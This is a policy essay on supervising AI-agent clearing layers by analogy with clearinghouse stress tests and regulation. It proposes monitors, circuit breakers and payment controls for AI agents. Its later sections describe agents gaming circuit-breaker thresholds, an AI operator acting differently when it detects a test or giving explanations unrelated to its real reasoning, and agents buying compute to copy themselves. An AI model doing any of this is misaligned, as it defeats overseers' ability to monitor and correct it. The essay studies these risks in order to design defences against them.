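An operator could run the exit tests just described and withhold any results it dislikes, so someone outside the company needs the power to demand them. Clearinghouses already answer to outside supervisors, who apply international standards and use stress tests and rehearsals to check compliance.

### What supervisors demand of a clearinghouse

The main standards for clearinghouses are the 24 principles that CPSS and IOSCO published in 2012, which national authorities turn into rules. A clearinghouse must hold enough money to survive the failure of its largest one or two members, and it must plan to restore critical systems within two hours of a disruption. It also needs clear lines of responsibility, published rules, and objective, public entry criteria.

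The two-hour target is for planning and doesn't guarantee recovery within that time. The seven outages at CME's clearinghouse in 2025 averaged more than two hours.

In an annual report, the Bank of England (2026) describes how it supervises clearinghouses and payment systems in Britain. A committee with at least three independent members oversees the work. Supervisors review the clearinghouses' risk models, follow data on margin and default funds, and can order a firm to fix serious weaknesses. The Bank recently fined Vocalink, a payments technology company, £11.9 million for failing to comply fully with one of these orders.

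The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) gives the latest public test results, covering ICE Clear Europe, LCH and LME Clear. In the scenario, world trade fragments and government debts come under pressure. Over two days, leading UK shares fall by 16%, Brent crude oil by 17% and copper by 10%. The Bank rates this as a 1 in 3,500 event, based on past market movements. Two members then fail at each clearing service, and the Bank picks the pair whose failure would use up the most shared money. It also assumes that no surviving member takes over the failed members' clients, so the clearinghouse must also close out the clients' positions.

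| Clearing service | Share of the surviving members' fund used | Share used after adding the cost of selling large positions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE Clear Europe, futures and options | 19% | 39% |
| LME Clear, base metals | 12% | 53% |
| LCH, currency contracts | 0% | 16% |
| LCH, repos | 0.4% | 0.4% |

No fund ran out. The last column shows the results if a clearinghouse can sell only a quarter of a normal day's trading volume each day, so it carries the risk of a large position for longer. This limit more than quadrupled the damage at LME Clear. Nasdaq had the same problem in 2018, when it had to sell one trader's huge position in a small market.

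The results depend heavily on which way prices move. In the 2024 test, metal prices moved in the opposite direction from the 2025 test, and nine of LME Clear's non-bank members lost more than they had put up. None did in 2025. Early in 2026, conflict in the Middle East pushed Brent crude up from about $72 a barrel to about $118, and Britain's clearinghouses kept working without disruption. The Bank's main scenario had Brent falling, but the Bank had also run the scenario in reverse, which used 30% of the fund at ICE Clear Europe.

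The Bank then tried about 1,000 severe scenarios, chosen from 50,000 generated by computer from past price movements. Fewer than ten exhausted the money at any clearinghouse. Nobody could do this for a layer of AI agents yet, because there is no long record of AI models failing. The Bank's "reverse stress test" would be easier to copy, because it involves making the assumptions harsher until the money runs out and doesn't require an estimate of how likely each disaster is. At ICE Clear Europe, the fund ran out under the main scenario only with at least three failures plus the extra selling costs.

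The EU's last completed test, published in July 2024, found its clearinghouses resilient overall, according to Agence Europe's *European Securities and Markets Authority publishes its fifth report on resilience*, but also found gaps in how they handled concentrated positions, according to Finadium's *ESMA*. In April 2026, ESMA (2026) launched the next test, which covers 16 clearinghouses. It will be the first to measure the combined effects on everyone else when clearinghouses carry out their recovery plans or authorities step in. The results are due in early 2027.

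Clearinghouses also rehearse a default together every two years. In November 2025, 38 of them simulated the failure of a fictional member they all shared (Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026)). The Bank of England found no major setbacks, though participants wanted clearinghouses to use more similar auction websites and communication channels. Separate rehearsals at each clearinghouse would probably not have revealed this problem, because it arises when the same few people have to bid in many auctions at once.

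### Owners, members and the operator's own money

The shareholders of a clearinghouse earn fees on the trades it handles, while the members cover most of any large loss. Suppose lower margin would bring in an extra $1 million of fees a year but add two percentage points to the annual chance of an $80 million loss beyond a failed member's collateral. On average, the change costs $1.6 million a year, which is more than it earns. But an operator with only $5 million at risk expects to lose just $100,000 a year, so it has a reason to go ahead. In general, lower margin benefits the operator if

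*extra fees > added chance of a loss × operator's capital at risk*

This operator would need to risk at least $50 million before the change stopped being profitable. Large banks that belong to clearinghouses have argued for bigger contributions for this reason. EU rules base the first contribution on a quarter of the clearinghouse's own minimum capital, so it doesn't rise automatically with the size of the default fund.

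Clearinghouses reply that this money is there to keep the operator careful, and that members should pay for the risks they bring. Members who stand to lose less may also bid less keenly when the clearinghouse auctions a failed member's positions. If idle money costs 8% a year, another $45 million of capital would cost $3.6 million a year, more than twice the average loss it would prevent, and members would probably pay for it through higher fees. The operator should have enough at stake to notice its mistakes, but a supervisor who refused to allow the lower margin would prevent the same loss much more cheaply than extra capital would.

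A clearing layer that only judges work may have nothing at stake. Suppose a more careful check costs the operator an extra 60 cents a job and reduces wrong decisions from 3% to 1%. If each wrong decision costs a member $100, the check saves members $2 a job on average. The operator will pay for the check only if it must cover at least 30% of members' losses from its mistakes, or if it expects to lose members otherwise. Members can easily leave a small layer, but leaving one that nearly everyone uses is much harder.

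### Who would supervise an agent layer

The nearest existing model is the British regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury decides which suppliers to include. According to its July 2026 announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the first four were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, plus Oracle. In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

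The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the nine companies. They can require scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

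The EU has a similar regime, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of the suppliers it covers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg are also on the British list, while IBM, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services and the London Stock Exchange Group are not. European regulators began with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, which is a sensible way to find a hub like ION, the brokers' software supplier.

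None of the nine British designations is for a company whose main business is AI models. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as finance uses more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). One reason may be firms' growing reliance on outside suppliers, which provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important in a 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of these outside systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A supervisor therefore couldn't learn much about a clearing layer's AI by asking its members.

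An agent layer could easily fall outside both regimes. The British one covers only services to UK financial firms, and only the resilience of those services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The manufacturer, the legal firm and the data firm in the earlier example are not financial firms, so if a layer served 100,000 firms like them and stopped for a week, these regulators would have no power over it. If some banks joined and the Treasury designated the layer, the regulators could look at outages that affected the banks. They still couldn't use this regime to examine whether the layer was judging legal drafts fairly, because a layer can be biased and still be resilient.

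Other laws might cover part of the layer's work. A layer that moved large sums could need supervision as a payment system, and one that guaranteed jobs might count as an insurer in some countries. A layer that only judged and kept records would probably fit neither category, even though the proposals for those functions are the most developed. Reid and colleagues identify a more general version of this gap, in which agents cause failures that span organisations and that neither a single firm nor a voluntary group is well placed to fix.

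Until a legislature closes the gap, members could use their contracts with the operator to appoint an outside auditor, give it access to the records and have it publish the results. This would work reasonably well while members could still credibly threaten to leave. A public supervisor should take over before they lose that ability, and the exit tests would show when this was about to happen.

### Turning the tools into checks

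| Tool in finance | Check for an agent layer | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on concentrated positions | Share of unfinished work that runs on each AI model, by value | More than 20% on one model |
| Money to cover the largest failures | Number of members that could fail together before the fund ran out | Fewer than use the most popular model |
| Reviews of risk models | Outside reviewers judge a random sample of decisions again | More than 0.5% wrong |
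| Members' complaints | Time taken by appeals, share upheld and reasons | Reviewers find many mistakes that nobody appealed |
| Rehearsed defaults | Unannounced shutdown, with live jobs handed to another service | Urgent jobs still waiting after two hours |

These warning signs are illustrative, and a supervisor would have to adjust them to the work.

The first check depends on members accurately declaring which model they use, so the supervisor should compare a sample of these declarations with the model companies' billing records. The value of agents' transactions matters more than the number of agents, since one agent with a $1 million contract could do more damage than thousands buying data for cents.

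The second check is a reverse stress test. Suppose a layer has 1,000 members, each failed member would leave an average of $10,000 uncovered, and the fund holds $300,000. The fund covers 30 failures, far more than the two that the financial standard might require. But if 270 members use the same model, a fault in that model would empty the fund if it bankrupted one in nine of them. The supervisor should test each popular model in turn, because the most widely used model may not be the one whose failure costs most.

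Reviewers can catch common mistakes by checking a small random sample of decisions. In the earlier time-zone example, the layer judged 500 of its 5,000 daily jobs wrongly. Reviewers who checked 50 random jobs a day would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one of these on the first day. They would take about 20 days on average to find a fault that affected only one job in 1,000. If they check 3,000 random decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the mistakes they see, so they shouldn't simply apply the operator's own rulebook. They should also check a larger share of the expensive jobs, because a purely random sample would consist mostly of cheaper ones.

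Appeals reveal mistakes that reviewers can miss when they check a random sample of decisions, because a seller usually knows much more about its own job than a reviewer does. Few appeals could mean that the layer is accurate or that its members have given up on appealing. Comparing appeals with the errors found in the random sample would help show which is true. Someone independent of the operator should hear at least the large cases.

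For the last check, rival layers could all stop using the same popular model on the same afternoon. If each layer rehearsed alone, its members would find plenty of spare capacity elsewhere. A joint rehearsal would show how much spare capacity is left when all the layers need it at once. The 38 clearinghouses' joint exercise similarly found problems that separate exercises might have missed.

### The layer as a control point

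A clearing layer could also help authorities restrict dangerous agents. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues for using the financial system in this way. Its author, Denton, works on the Bank's payments operations but writes in a personal capacity.

The argument starts from the idea that money makes agents much more capable, because they could use it to hire people, advertise or rent computers to copy themselves onto. An agent may have no single physical off switch because its software can run on many machines in several countries. Payments are easier to control because a fairly small number of companies handle most of them and can see and block individual transactions. Banks already do this to enforce sanctions and stop money laundering.

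Denton suggests that authorities could require people to register wallets that agents control, limit how much those wallets spend and on what, and tighten the rules for software that connects to payment services. Payment companies could also flag unusual transactions for review. In high-risk situations, someone would have the power to cut agents off completely. Agents would have a more restricted set of accounts, without any change to people's existing financial freedom.

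The proposal's main attraction is that the authorities can relax these limits without retraining any model if agents prove safer than expected. They can also act without knowing why an agent is misbehaving. Cryptocurrency weakens this control, since an agent could pay from a wallet that no bank manages. Denton replies that agents would still need exchanges to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop hubs. The payments data partly support this, because a few hundred addresses account for most of the agent payments that ASPERN traces. But an agent that could buy everything it needed with stablecoins would be harder to stop.

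A clearing layer would give more control than a payment company. It might have records of which firm owned each agent, what job the agent had accepted and whether it had a history of breaking rules. It could therefore stop one risky job and let the firm's other agents continue.

The more precisely a layer can control agents, the more easily someone can abuse it. Denton borrows two terms from the political scientists Farrell and Newman. A network's hub has a "panopticon" effect because it can observe everyone's transactions, and a "chokepoint" effect because it can block them. A government could see which law firms a campaign group was hiring and stop the group from paying them. A commercial operator could study members' purchases and launch a competing service, or settle its own agents' jobs faster than everyone else's.

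False alarms would also be common if dangerous agents were rare. Suppose 10 of a layer's 100,000 agents are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of them but flags 1% of harmless agents. The detector would flag 9 dangerous agents and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the layer froze them all, more than 99% of the frozen agents would be harmless. The layer could lift a freeze in seconds, but a small firm that missed its deadlines during a two-week freeze might not get its customers back. Spending limits would usually be a better first response, because most harmless agents could keep working while a person reviewed the case.

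A supervisor could make abuse harder by requiring written grounds for every freeze, an automatic end date and a quick appeal to an outside body. The financial principle of open access would also help, because the operator would have to justify any refusal by citing a published rule. Favouritism needs a different test, since each decision might look reasonable on its own. The supervisor could submit matched jobs under different owners' names and compare the results. If the operator approved 95% of its friends' jobs and 90% of its rivals', the supervisor would need about 430 jobs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

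These safeguards work much better against a company than against a government that controls the supervisor. Denton leaves open whether a central bank, consumer regulators, industry bodies or a new authority should hold each power. Splitting the powers would reduce the danger. For instance, the body that can order a freeze shouldn't also hear appeals. The layer could also collect less information, because an operator can't hand over purchase details it doesn't have. This would make its records less useful for judging work, so a high-stakes layer might have to accept some of the risk of keeping more.

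### Circuit breakers and agents that exploit them

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that very general AI abilities might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model. Testing each agent separately could miss this, so they propose controls on the market where agents trade.

One control is a circuit breaker, a set of automatic rules that slow or stop activity when risk passes a threshold. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The circuit breaker might first charge fast-moving agents more per transaction or limit their number of requests. At its most severe, it would pause all non-essential activity across the market. Each halt would automatically start an investigation, and full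 activity could resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Stopping an agent is harder if it has already passed parts of its job to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track all delegated work so that overseers can stop it too. They also want a safe way to restart jobs after a false alarm. In the three-purchase example, a breaker that stopped the drafting agent would also have to stop the data firm's agent, or the firm would keep charging for data that nobody could use.

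Brunnermeier's worry that AI traders could trigger halts to shut out rivals applies here too. Suppose a market normally handles 6,000 payments an hour and pauses at 10,000. An attacker could stop it by sending 4,000 one-cent payments between its own wallets. The attacker would keep the cents and pay only the network fees, which at a quarter of a cent each would total $10. A breaker that measured the value of payments would be little better, because the attacker could send the same $1,000 back and forth. Counting only payments between verified, unrelated owners would be safer. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to have identities linked to legal owners, which would make this possible.

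Agents could also stay just below a threshold, or rush to finish their business when they expect a halt, which could cause the spike that triggers it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest withholding details of the oversight system from agents. This conflicts with the financial principle that members should be able to read the rules, and agents might still infer a fixed threshold from when halts occur. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the right of appeal and the kinds of behaviour that can trigger a halt, but choose the exact threshold at random within a published range. The supervisor would know the threshold and could check afterwards that the operator had applied it.

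Even a well-designed breaker may act too late. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, monitoring or intervening while agents are running does not change the chance of an irreversible, system-wide disaster. Only measures taken beforehand do, such as limiting how many agents depend on one model. They assume that no review can intercept the irreversible act. That need not be true of payments in a clearing layer, because the layer can hold them until an appeal window closes. It is true of publishing a trade secret or signing a contract with a bad indemnity clause. A layer should therefore use breakers for payments and require advance approval for actions that nobody can undo.

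### When the operator is an AI system

An AI system might eventually run the layer itself, setting members' stakes and judging their work with little human involvement. This would remove the ability, which financial supervisors rely on, to ask managers why they made a decision and hold them responsible if the answer is bad.

Reed and colleagues point out that regulation generally assumes people understand the risks of their business and can control them. A language model can plausibly explain a decision, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached it. An agent's behaviour can also drift as it interacts with others, so the findings of last year's inspection may no longer apply. Knowledge of the risks is also split between the company that trained the model, which knows its weaknesses but not every use, and the firm using it, which knows the job but may not know its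 weaknesses.

A supervisor can still check a good deal without understanding the system's reasoning:

- **Replay old cases.** Before an update, the operator reruns 1,000 past decisions. The time-zone fault would have changed about 100 of them, which anyone would notice. Repeating this monthly would also reveal drift.
- **Plant cases with known answers.** The supervisor mixes test jobs into the normal flow. They have to look ordinary, in case the system behaves differently when it detects a test.
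- **Change the evidence.** If the system claims to have ignored an agent's own report, the supervisor alters only that report and runs the case again. A different verdict suggests that the claim was false.
- **Inspect the fixed limits.** Conventional software outside the AI system can cap hourly payments or block unfamiliar accounts. People can read this code and test it.
- **Take control.** The supervisor stops the AI and has people or another system settle the waiting jobs from the records.

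The third check concerns the evidence floor in RAILS, which depends on verifiers correctly declaring what they relied on. An AI verifier could get this wrong without intending to deceive. Each version would need to be run several times, because a language model's answer can change by chance.

These checks can't show how the system will handle a situation that nobody has thought to test. They are more convincing for routine jobs, which supply thousands of past cases, than for a rare crisis in which many members fail at once. In such a crisis, the layer's rules could require a named person to approve any decision to declare a large member in default or close the whole market. That person would need time to think and enough practice to disagree with the system, or the approval would become a formality.

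The layer also needs an owner that a court can hold liable. The Bank of England could fine Vocalink because Vocalink was a company with money and a legal duty to obey. An AI operator might belong to a small company with few assets, whose shareholders could avoid paying for a large loss. A supervisor could refuse to approve the layer until its owner had put up enough capital and accepted responsibility in writing for what the system did.
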